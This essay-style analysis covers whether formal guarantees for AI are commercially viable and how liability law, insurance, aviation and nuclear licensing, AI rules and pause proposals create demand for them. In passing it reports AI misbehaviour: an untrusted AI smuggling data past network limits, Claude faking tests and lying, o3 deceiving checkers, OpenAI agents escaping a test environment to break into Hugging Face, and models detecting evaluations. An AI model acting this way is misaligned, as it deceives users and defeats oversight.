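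When the programmer is an untrusted AI, the specification has to rule out deliberate sabotage as well as mistakes. A program that secretly copied customers' files to another computer could satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes. A stronger specification could forbid all network traffic except to approved addresses, and the AI couldn't get around that by writing clever code. But it might still hide the customers' data in messages to an approved address.

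Verified software can restrict what an AI can reach, but it doesn't change what the AI tries to do. Suppose engineers prove that a server delivers each of a model's answers, unaltered, to the user who asked and to nobody else. The server treats the model's weights as data, so the proof holds whatever numbers they contain. If the model gives a user correct instructions for making a toxin, the server will deliver those unaltered too.

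## Whether AI can be sold profitably without guarantees

The commercial argument for guarantees has four steps. AI makes mistakes, so people have to check its work. Checking takes so long that companies save little by using AI. They therefore keep it out of their most valuable operations. The sales that remain don't bring in enough to pay for training new models.

Suppose an accountant who costs £30 an hour needs an hour for a job that AI does for £2. If checking the AI's work takes the accountant 20 minutes, and one job in ten has to be redone, the average cost per job is £2 + £10 + £3 = £15, half the cost of using the accountant alone. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average cost rises to £30 and the company saves nothing. A guarantee that made checking unnecessary would restore the saving, as long as the guarantee was cheap.

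### Who makes the argument

The Safeguarded AI programme made the third step part of its case for public money. In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple predicted that a gatekeeper would allow AI to be used in business-critical and other work that depends on reliability, rather than just in entertainment, media, advertising and sales. The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one area where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Its examples were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

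In her 2026 thesis, Ammann puts the benefits at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because £200 million a year for 20 years is worth about £2.5 billion today at a discount rate of 5%. She also comes close to stating the first two steps when she writes that some fields still need a person overseeing AI at every step, and that society loses useful applications "because the trust is not there".

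Neither thesis concludes that AI companies will fail without guarantees. In his model of competition between AI powers, Dalrymple estimated that even after a successful programme, guaranteed AI would earn only 20% as much profit as unconstrained AI. If that is right, companies don't need guarantees to stay in business.

The fourth step has supporters. Frankly's *AI Business Model Sustainability*, an analysis on a personal website, concludes from published financial data that leading AI companies appear unable to keep operating without a constant supply of new capital. Even if that is right, it makes guarantees necessary only if unreliability is causing the losses.

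Dalrymple's estimate that 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tightly specifiable tasks does little to support the argument, because it measures what those tasks produce now, not what guarantees would add. If AI with proofs made all of them 20% more productive, GDP would rise by 1% to 2.4%. The estimate also includes tasks where mistakes do little harm and nobody needs a proof. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the range was a lot, but far less than AI could do without the restriction to tightly specifiable tasks.

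The estimate is a problem for the view that AI can't be sold without guarantees. If buyers insisted on guarantees as strict as Dalrymple's, AI couldn't be sold in about nine-tenths of the economy, because nobody could write the specifications. Looser guarantees would cover more of the economy but leave more for people to check.

### How small error rates add up

Even a low error rate can make a long job likely to fail. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require cutting the failure rate from one in 1,000 steps to about one in 100,000.

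This calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the whole job, but often someone can catch and fix it. If an automatic test catches 90% of the errors and the AI redoes those steps, about one step in 10,000 contains an uncaught error, and the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time. If nobody can check the steps but anyone can see whether the finished job is right, the AI can start again after each failure. It will need 2.7 attempts on average, which costs less than £6 at £2 an attempt.

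Starting again doesn't help if the AI has already sent money to the wrong person. The test also has to be one the AI can't cheat on. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, mentions a complaint by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Claude sometimes fakes tests and lies about it. A programmer who can't rely on the tests has to read the code, which takes more work than running tests.

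Dalrymple himself proposes handling rare failures with more AIs rather than proofs. He imagines 20 of them working together, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per day of turning against the people it works for. If their failures are independent, the chance that 11 of them turn on the same day is less than one in 10²⁷. But if a flaw that affects all 20 at once has a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring, the group fails at least that often, however many AIs it contains.

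Labenz asked in the interview whether many copies of Claude would fail together. Dalrymple thinks that giving the AIs different system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour) is probably enough, and that using models from several companies would help further. He bases the claim about system prompts on his own unpublished experiments, so a buyer would have to measure how often the AIs fail together before relying on their votes.

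### What a guarantee is worth

If one task in 1,000 fails and each failure costs £5,000, the average loss is £5 a task. A guarantee that removes 90% of the failures would save £4.50 a task, so a company that cares only about its average costs would pay at most that much for it. The other 10% of failures might come from faulty sensors, or from events that the world model leaves out.

Writing the specification and the world model costs about the same however many tasks a company uses them for. At £4.50 a task, a guarantee is worth up to £4.5 million to a company with a million tasks, enough to pay for a team of engineers, but at most £45,000 to a company with 10,000 tasks.

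Several things reduce the £4.50:

- **Cheaper checks.** If a person can catch the same failures in three minutes, at a cost of £1.50, the company won't pay more than £1.50 for the guarantee.
- **Rejected work.** If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of tasks and a person charges £30 to handle each of them, that costs £1.50 a task on average and leaves the guarantee worth £3.
- **Better AI.** If the failure rate falls to one in 10,000, the guarantee is worth only 45p.

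The evidence is mixed on whether checkers reject too much good work. Staff would have to read most of the correct chatbot answers themselves if they used Amazon's checker, but the airline agent that He and colleagues tested did more useful work with a verifier than with any of the alternatives.

Guarantees can become more valuable as AI gets more reliable, because people give it bigger jobs. Labenz expects that within two years an AI may do three months' work from a single prompt, with a chance of between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 that it actively works against its user. If that cost £1 million, the average loss would be £100 to £1,000 a job. A guarantee that prevented 90% of that loss would be worth £90 to £900. That is far more than £4.50 but still small compared with three months of a professional's salary, so many companies would use the AI without the guarantee.

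The calculation changes when one failure could destroy the company. A business that can't survive a loss of £1 billion will pay more than the average loss to avoid it, unless someone else, such as an insurer, agrees to bear the risk.

### What companies buy without proofs

*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, June 2026) reported a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% had cut costs by less than 10% after investing in AI. Savings could be this small because checking the AI's work used them up, or because the AI was too expensive. Axios describes companies realizing how much they spend on Claude, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". If the price of AI is the problem, a guarantee that raises the price makes it worse.

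Companies have nevertheless bought much more AI since then. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that most of this revenue came from charges based on how much data the models process, so customers were using the product and not just holding subscriptions. Those customers can leave at any time, according to the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Their continued spending suggests that they find the models useful without proofs, though some of it may be on experiments that they will later drop.

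OpenAI's sales have moved in the same direction. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business sales had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Advertising, one of the fields where reliability matters less according to the 2024 thesis, is still a small business for OpenAI. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August the company was on course to earn $1 billion a year from adverts, compared with total revenue of $10 billion a quarter.

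Landymore attributes Anthropic's strength with business customers to its coding tools. Software is critical to many businesses and a bug can be expensive, but programmers can run tests, try new code on a few users and go back to the old version if it fails. They can therefore use an AI that makes mistakes, and some now give it large jobs. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology tools on its own, which would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Cheaper proofs may make such code more valuable, but customers already buy AI coding tools without them.

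Agents that deal with strangers are harder to trust. Labenz runs several agents at home, but he said on The Cognitive Revolution that he can't send them out to do everything for him, partly because people are good at tricking them. Dalrymple suggests that an agent should avoid any position where a dishonest partner could cause a loss it can't recover from. A shopper can do this by giving an agent a payment card with a £50 limit. The limit guarantees that the agent can't spend more than £50, and it requires no proof about the AI.

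AI companies' sales are evidence that the uses open to AI without guarantees can support a large business, but they don't measure how much the companies would have sold with guarantees. For example, they don't include a grid operator that has never bought an AI controller because it has no guarantee. The third step of the argument may therefore be right about some valuable uses. ARIA planned to test this by putting guaranteed systems into physical infrastructure, but it dropped that phase.

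### Why AI companies lose money

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell AI without formal guarantees about how their models behave, and both now earn most of their revenue from businesses. Their finances are very different:

| Company | Revenue, April–June 2026 | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Adjusted operating margin, April–June | Adjusted operating margin, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 19% | 15% |
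| OpenAI | about $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | −150% | −109% |

The adjusted margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs other than pay in shares. Anthropic's figure also excludes charitable charges. For each dollar of revenue between July and September, Anthropic made 15 cents on this measure and OpenAI lost $1.09. Since neither company offers safety proofs, the lack of them can't explain the difference.

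Anthropic does less well on stricter measures. Nolan reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company blamed expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Over the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. MarketWatch counts only one profitable quarter in the last seven.

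AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94 billion of that is an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money that lenders can convert into shares, and this debt grew on paper as the company became more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and points out that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

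OpenAI, by contrast, "remains far off from profitability", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). In the third quarter, its revenue grew by about $3.3 billion, but its costs grew by about $4.1 billion. It would have needed more than twice as much revenue to cover its total costs.

Most of this loss seems to come from developing new models. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports spending of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the audited accounts, lists research and development costs of $19.2 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion, so without research the loss would have been only $1.7 billion. The company also spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, so its other costs, including those of running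 ChatGPT, were lower than its revenue.

OpenAI can't stop its research, because customers would move to companies with better models. According to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, demand for OpenAI's newer models helped produce the latest growth. Anthropic faces the same pressure. Mowshowitz interprets the company as claiming in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

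Competition also lowers prices. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, slightly more than its operating loss. OpenAI cut the price of its latest models to attract business customers. A guarantee might let a company charge more at first, but the premium would shrink once its rivals could offer the same guarantee. ARIA is building its proof tools as open-source software, which would make it easier for rivals to catch up. Most of the benefit might then go to customers, as it does with other improvements in a competitive market.

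AI companies could still run out of money. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027. The $69.8 billion is about as much as it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, before any other expenses. Kahn warns that these commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed. Forecasts of demand are also uncertain. Landymore reports that OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

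Guarantees would help with these commitments only if they brought in many new customers or let companies charge much more. Guarantees would add costs at first, and companies already have faster ways to improve their finances. Anthropic, for example, plans to replace short-term computing contracts with cheaper long-term ones.

### Whether customers punish misaligned AI

Dalrymple now thinks the market favours well-behaved AI even without proofs. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "a misaligned product doesn't sell". His example is OpenAI's o3, which he calls a "pathological liar". He thinks OpenAI trained it too heavily to pass automatic tests, which rewarded it for deceiving the checker. He also thinks a model's good and bad traits are linked, so one that learns to cheat on tests will behave badly elsewhere, where customers will notice. In his view, AI companies have learned from this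 and now limit such training because it makes their products worse.

Labenz doubted that misaligned products fail to sell, and sales in 2026 don't show whether he was right. Dalrymple described Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as "steps in the wrong direction". Mowshowitz writes that people disliked both models, as well as Opus 5, and that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Dalrymple's theory predicts such a slowdown, but Mowshowitz also mentions other possible reasons for it: an impressive new model from OpenAI, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and a seasonal dip. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 47% that quarter.

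OpenAI's sales provide a second test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet OpenAI's revenue for the quarter rose by nearly 50%, so the break-in didn't stop companies from buying. Customers may take longer than a quarter to change suppliers, though, and the agents escaped from a test environment, so the incident didn't show that the products on sale were unsafe.

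Customers can punish a company only for failures they notice, and they have the most reason to do so when they are the ones harmed. A programmer whose assistant lies about test results loses an afternoon and may switch to a rival. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, which wasn't the customer whose spending would have paid for better containment. If a model inserted a subtle weakness that nobody found for years, the company that sold the model might lose no sales.

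This weakens the commercial argument whether or not Dalrymple is right. If customers punish bad behaviour, companies have a reason to fix it, and can often do so without proofs. If customers don't, AI without guarantees will keep selling. People who aren't customers may then need protection, but market demand for guarantees won't provide it.

### Where proof could decide whether AI pays

A company can do without a proof when it can measure how often an AI fails and afford the failures. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate below one in 1,000, which many businesses can manage. But if a failure would cost £1 billion, keeping the average loss below £1 a task requires a failure rate below one in a billion, which few companies could establish by testing. If the loss is also irreversible and there is no simpler way to limit it, proof may be the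 only way to make the AI worth using.

The company also needs a specification it can write down and a world model it can trust. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple says it is fortunate that many well-defined problems are in critical infrastructure, where reliability matters most. He names supply chains, aerospace, drug manufacturing and power grids. Labenz adds that Amazon has proved that one cloud customer can't break out of their container and affect another's. The same proof protects every customer, so each has to pay only a tiny share of its cost.

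The examples in the 2024 thesis differ in how much they need proof. A clinical trial takes months or years, so experts have time to check an AI's design before the first patient joins. A mobile network aims signals at phones too quickly for people to check, but a mistake usually means a poor connection, and the operator can measure how often that happens. In a supply chain, a late delivery of clothing does little harm, but a missing medicine can be fatal. None of these uses needs proof throughout, although a company might buy a guarantee for the riskiest part.

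The grid is a better candidate because a bad decision can cut off millions of people, and operators can't measure the failure rate by causing blackouts. Even there, the guarantee is worth only what it adds to the best alternative. Suppose an AI that acts alone would save £200 million a year, and one whose plans human operators approve would save £150 million. The guarantee is worth at most £50 million a year, because the operator could save the other £150 million without it. If the AI had to react within a second, nobody could approve its plans in time, and the guarantee could be worth most of the £200 million.

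## Liability, insurance and licensing as sources of demand

A blackout also harms people who had no say in whether the grid operator bought a guarantee. Suppose a company saves £10 each time it uses AI for a job, and each job has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a stranger £200,000 of damage. The damage averages £20 a job, which is more than the company saves, but the company and its AI supplier still profit because strangers bear the loss. A guarantee that cost £2 a job and prevented 90% of the accidents would save strangers an average of £18 a job, but neither the company nor its supplier would have a reason to pay for it.

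Liability law can create demand for safety by making companies compensate the people they harm. Insurers cover that liability for a regular premium, and may charge safer companies less. Licensing authorities can forbid a product until its maker shows that it is safe enough.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested requiring a precaution if it costs less than the average loss it prevents. A company that skipped the £2 guarantee would be negligent, because the guarantee prevents £18 of damage. If the guarantee cost £25, the company could skip it and the strangers would bear their own losses.

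Under strict liability, the company pays for accidents however careful it was. Without the guarantee, it would owe £20 a job on average, more than the £10 it saves, so it would stop using the AI. If it bought the guarantee, it would pay £2 a job for it and an average of £2 for the remaining accidents, and keep £6 of the £10 saving.

Under negligence law, a company can use a proof as evidence that it took reasonable care. If the court accepts that evidence, the company owes nothing, even for an accident that happened because the world model was wrong. Under strict liability, the company owes damages however careful it was, so a proof helps it only by preventing accidents, and proving an irrelevant property doesn't help at all.

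Negligence law creates no demand for proofs if judges consider ordinary testing careful enough, but following common practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them. A court could reason similarly about a company that used an unverified software library when a verified one was free.

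Both rules give too little incentive when the damage could exceed what the company owns. If a company worth £1 billion has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing £100 billion of damage, the average damage is £10 million a year, but the company expects to lose only £100,000.

### The EU's product liability directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict product liability to software, including AI. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

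Member states have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. Germany published its law in October, but Austria's parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article by an Austrian software developer.

The liability is strict only once a claimant shows that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could be expected to use the product and whether it keeps learning after it is sold. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a competitor's verified product wouldn't by itself prove a defect.

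The injured person normally has to prove the defect and its connection to the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the person need only show that a defect is likely for the court to presume one, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. A formal proof could help the company do so if it covered the alleged defect. For example, a proof that a robot arm never presses harder than a safe limit could help its maker only if the alleged defect was excessive force.

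The European Parliament and Council also kept a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. As better verification tools spread, manufacturers may find it harder to argue that a bug was undiscoverable. Claude's attempts to verify open-source libraries, for example, exposed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed.

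When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as a gatekeeper's would be, the court must also take into account any failure to prevent it. The directive overrides contractual disclaimers, so the seller of a gatekeeper couldn't use one to avoid paying an injured person.

The directive leaves out much of the harm that AI might do. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, along with the losses that follow from these. It doesn't cover property or data used exclusively for work, so Hugging Face would have no claim under it for the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses caused by an AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes the client bear its AI agent's losses.

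The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to sue over negligence involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that the debate now also includes harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

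### American courts

In the United States, state law governs most injury claims. In many states, a product's design is defective only if the maker could have used a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger. A claimant could argue that verified software was such an alternative, but would have to show that it was practical and would have prevented the injury.

Courts in early cases considered other questions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's death. The judge treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. The company agreed to settle the following January, so no jury decided how safe such an app has to be.

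In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver-assistance system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use the system on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated its abilities. A proof that the steering software matched its specification wouldn't have addressed either complaint.

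### How insurers price AI

An insurer sets a premium by estimating the average loss, then adding its expenses and the cost of holding enough capital to survive a bad year. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing £100,000 in a year. The average loss is £1,000 per company, or £10 million in total. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed £13 million, so the insurer needs about £3 million of extra capital. At a cost of 5% a year, this adds £15 to each premium.

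Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and a single flaw would make them all fail at once. The average loss is still £10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of losing £1 billion. Holding capital to cover that loss would cost about £50 million a year, or £5,000 per company. The premium rises from about £1,015 to £6,000, before expenses, although no individual company has become riskier.

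Insurers struggle to price rare losses because they have few past claims to learn from. After 1,000 years of cover without a claim (for example, 200 similar companies over five years), the 3/n rule shows only that the annual risk of a claim is probably below 0.3%. The average loss on a £100 million policy could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to £300,000 a year.

A formal guarantee could narrow that range, but the insurer would still have to price the chance that the assumptions are wrong. If many customers relied on the same world model, a mistake in it could produce claims from all of them at once. An insurer might therefore prefer customers with different safeguards to ones who all rely on the same proof.

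Some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted a liability policy exclusion that applied to practically any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company that loses its cover this way bears the risk itself, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent harm, as long as it has enough money to pay for the harm it causes.

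Some insurers have begun to sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and bases its price on how well a model does in tests. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a model's performance falls well below its initial level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents, and has auditors check customers' safeguards and test their agents.

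These companies ask for test results, audits and records of how customers manage risk. When they launched these products, none advertised a discount for formal proof or said that cover required it. They could still give discounts privately, since insurers negotiate large policies individually. But an insurer can measure a chatbot's error rate far more easily than it can judge whether a formal specification covers the losses the insurer would have to pay for.

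### Aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators require that a failure that would probably destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from old accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, which gives one in a billion for each.

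Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor fails, but testing can't establish the very low failure rates that critical aircraft software needs. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, therefore sets objectives for how developers write and check the code, rather than a maximum failure rate. The most critical software has 71 objectives. For example, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and show that their tests exercise every condition that can affect a decision.

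A supplement to this standard, DO-333, lets developers meet some of the objectives with formal proofs. Airbus used proofs in place of some tests on software for its A380. Aviation therefore creates demand for proofs wherever they cost less than the tests they replace, but manufacturers can still certify aircraft without them.

Certification also depends on having the right requirements. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software on both aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented the crashes.

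Canada's nuclear regulator came much closer to demanding a proof in the late 1980s, when it doubted the software that would shut down the reactors at the Darlington power station in an emergency. It held up the operating licence until engineers had written the requirements as mathematical tables, derived similar tables from the code and compared the two, all by hand. The regulator then licensed the plant, on condition that the operator later redesign the software to make it easier to maintain.

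Darlington's shutdown software was unusually well suited to proof. It was a small program that compared readings such as temperature and pressure with set limits and shut the reactor down when a reading passed its limit. Its requirements could be written as a table, and nobody has a comparable table for a chatbot.

Nuclear licensing as a whole doesn't depend on formal proof. In Britain, for instance, a plant's operator must present a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is safe enough, supported by evidence such as engineering calculations, tests, inspections and operating experience. Regulators can't rely on liability alone to make plants safe, because an accident could cost more than any operator could pay. American law requires operators to buy $500 million of private insurance per site and to share the cost of larger accidents, but it caps their combined liability at roughly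 $16 billion.

### Driverless cars

Regulators also let Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operate even though nobody has proved its central neural networks safe. American car makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which were written for cars with human drivers. California also requires one permit to operate driverless cars and another to charge passengers. Neither permit requires a formal proof about the driving software.

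The main public evidence for Waymo's safety is statistical. By the end of September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

In a 2024 study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re counted nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. It would have expected 78 and 26 from human drivers over the same distance. These figures measure what an insurer pays for, so it can use them without understanding the neural network that drives the car.

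The figures are weaker evidence about deaths, which are rarer. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, roughly twice Waymo's mileage at that point. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so miles driven with an old version are evidence of the new version's safety only if the changes haven't made it worse.

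A self-driving car with a good average safety record can still have a specific fault. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software. Engineers could write down the rule about school buses, and a runtime checker could enforce it whenever the car recognised a stopped bus. But the guarantee would still depend on the car's perception system, which is usually a neural network.

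Regulators can accept this kind of evidence because each crash harms a limited number of people, human drivers provide a benchmark, and a company can start with a few cars and stop if the cars perform badly. None of these conditions holds for an AI that might help someone start a pandemic. Its first failure could be catastrophic, and years without a failure would show little about the risk in later years.

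### What AI rules ask for

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Claimants can't use a breach of the delayed high-risk duties to establish this presumption until those duties apply.

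Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models can sign an EU code of practice to show they comply with the AI Act. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, explains one of the code's commitments. A company must decide who oversees, owns and monitors systemic risks and who provides assurance that the controls work, and must give these people enough money, staff and computing power. This could lead a company to hire auditors or commission tests, and possibly proofs, but the commitment is about how the company organises its work and doesn't require it to prove anything about a model.

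California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate for models.

Britain has no law specifically on the safety of frontier models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements. They include a lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, inadequate liability and redress, and the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release".

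The committee's chapter on that last phrase is titled "Pre-release safety evidence", and the committee emphasises outside scrutiny rather than mathematical proof. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models only with the companies' voluntary cooperation, and it has no power to act when it disagrees with a company's assessment. Independent verification would let someone other than the developer check the evidence, whether it was a test, an audit or a proof.

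The committee also recommends a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. If Parliament created one, its effect on demand for proofs would depend on the wording. A duty to take reasonable steps would work like negligence law, and a developer could meet it with good testing where proofs were impractical. An absolute duty to prevent certain outcomes would give developers more reason to seek proofs, but nobody could currently prove compliance for a general-purpose chatbot.

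Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It wants whoever can best prevent harm to be responsible for it. This matters for proofs because a hospital that uses an AI model can't inspect its weights or redesign it, while the developer can do both and spread the cost over all its customers.

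On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, made independent verification one of four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that outside experts might work inside AI companies to check how they manage risk. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence.

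None of these rules or proposals requires a formal guarantee for an AI model. They require evidence, and leave companies, courts or regulators to decide how much is enough. Proofs could still be useful for narrow, critical parts of an AI system, as they have been in aviation. A regulator could, for example, require a developer to prove that the software around its agents blocks connections to unapproved servers. Inspectors could check the proof themselves, but they would also have to confirm that the company was running that software.

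## Pausing AI scaling until guarantees exist

A licensing authority usually judges a product that a company wants to sell. Some campaigners want governments to step in earlier, by stopping companies from training more capable models. Their proposals differ mainly in what would end the pause.

### Four ways to end a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab did so. The signatories wanted developers to spend the pause writing shared safety rules that would make AI "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but they didn't require the rules to work before training resumed.

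In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially every kind of thinking. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Scientists could reach that consensus through any kind of evidence, and the public could still oppose going ahead.

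Under a conditional pause, companies keep training more capable models until one reaches a danger threshold. For example, a regulator might test whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there, and set the threshold at 80% of the steps. A company whose model reached that threshold would have to stop until it presented a safety case for that danger. Supporters prefer this to stopping at once, partly because safety researchers would get to study more powerful models first. But the pause never starts if the test misses the danger, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

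PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, sets the strictest condition. Its proposal would let companies train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed, which it defines as "strong scientific consensus and proof that the AI alignment problem has been solved". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. PauseAI doesn't say that the proof must be mathematical, so it may mean very convincing evidence. Nobody has yet stated the alignment problem in a form that a proof checker could check.

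Tegmark and Omohundro clearly want guarantees in the form of mathematical proofs. They present their plan as infrastructure rather than a pause, but chips that run only software with a safety proof would keep every powerful AI switched off until someone proved it safe.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to evaluate risk and the ability to hold back AI development as separate requirements for safety. A pause that lasts until there is a proof of safety makes restraint depend on one demanding kind of risk evaluation. If nobody can produce the proof, development stays stopped even if other evidence suggests that the risk is low.

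### The argument for waiting

The argument for making a guarantee the condition has four premises:

- More capable AI could do harm that nobody can reverse.
- Testing can't rule that harm out.
- A formal guarantee could rule it out, and researchers are able to produce one.
- A pause would give them the time to do so.

Even people who oppose a pause often accept that the harm could be irreversible, for example if an AI copied itself to thousands of computers. Testing also has well-established limits.

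Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes whether anyone needs to rule the harm out completely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but believes that the right choices can make them "very small". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, waiting for a guarantee gains little. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He therefore wants evidence of danger before stopping, whereas PauseAI wants developers to wait until there is evidence that AI is safe.

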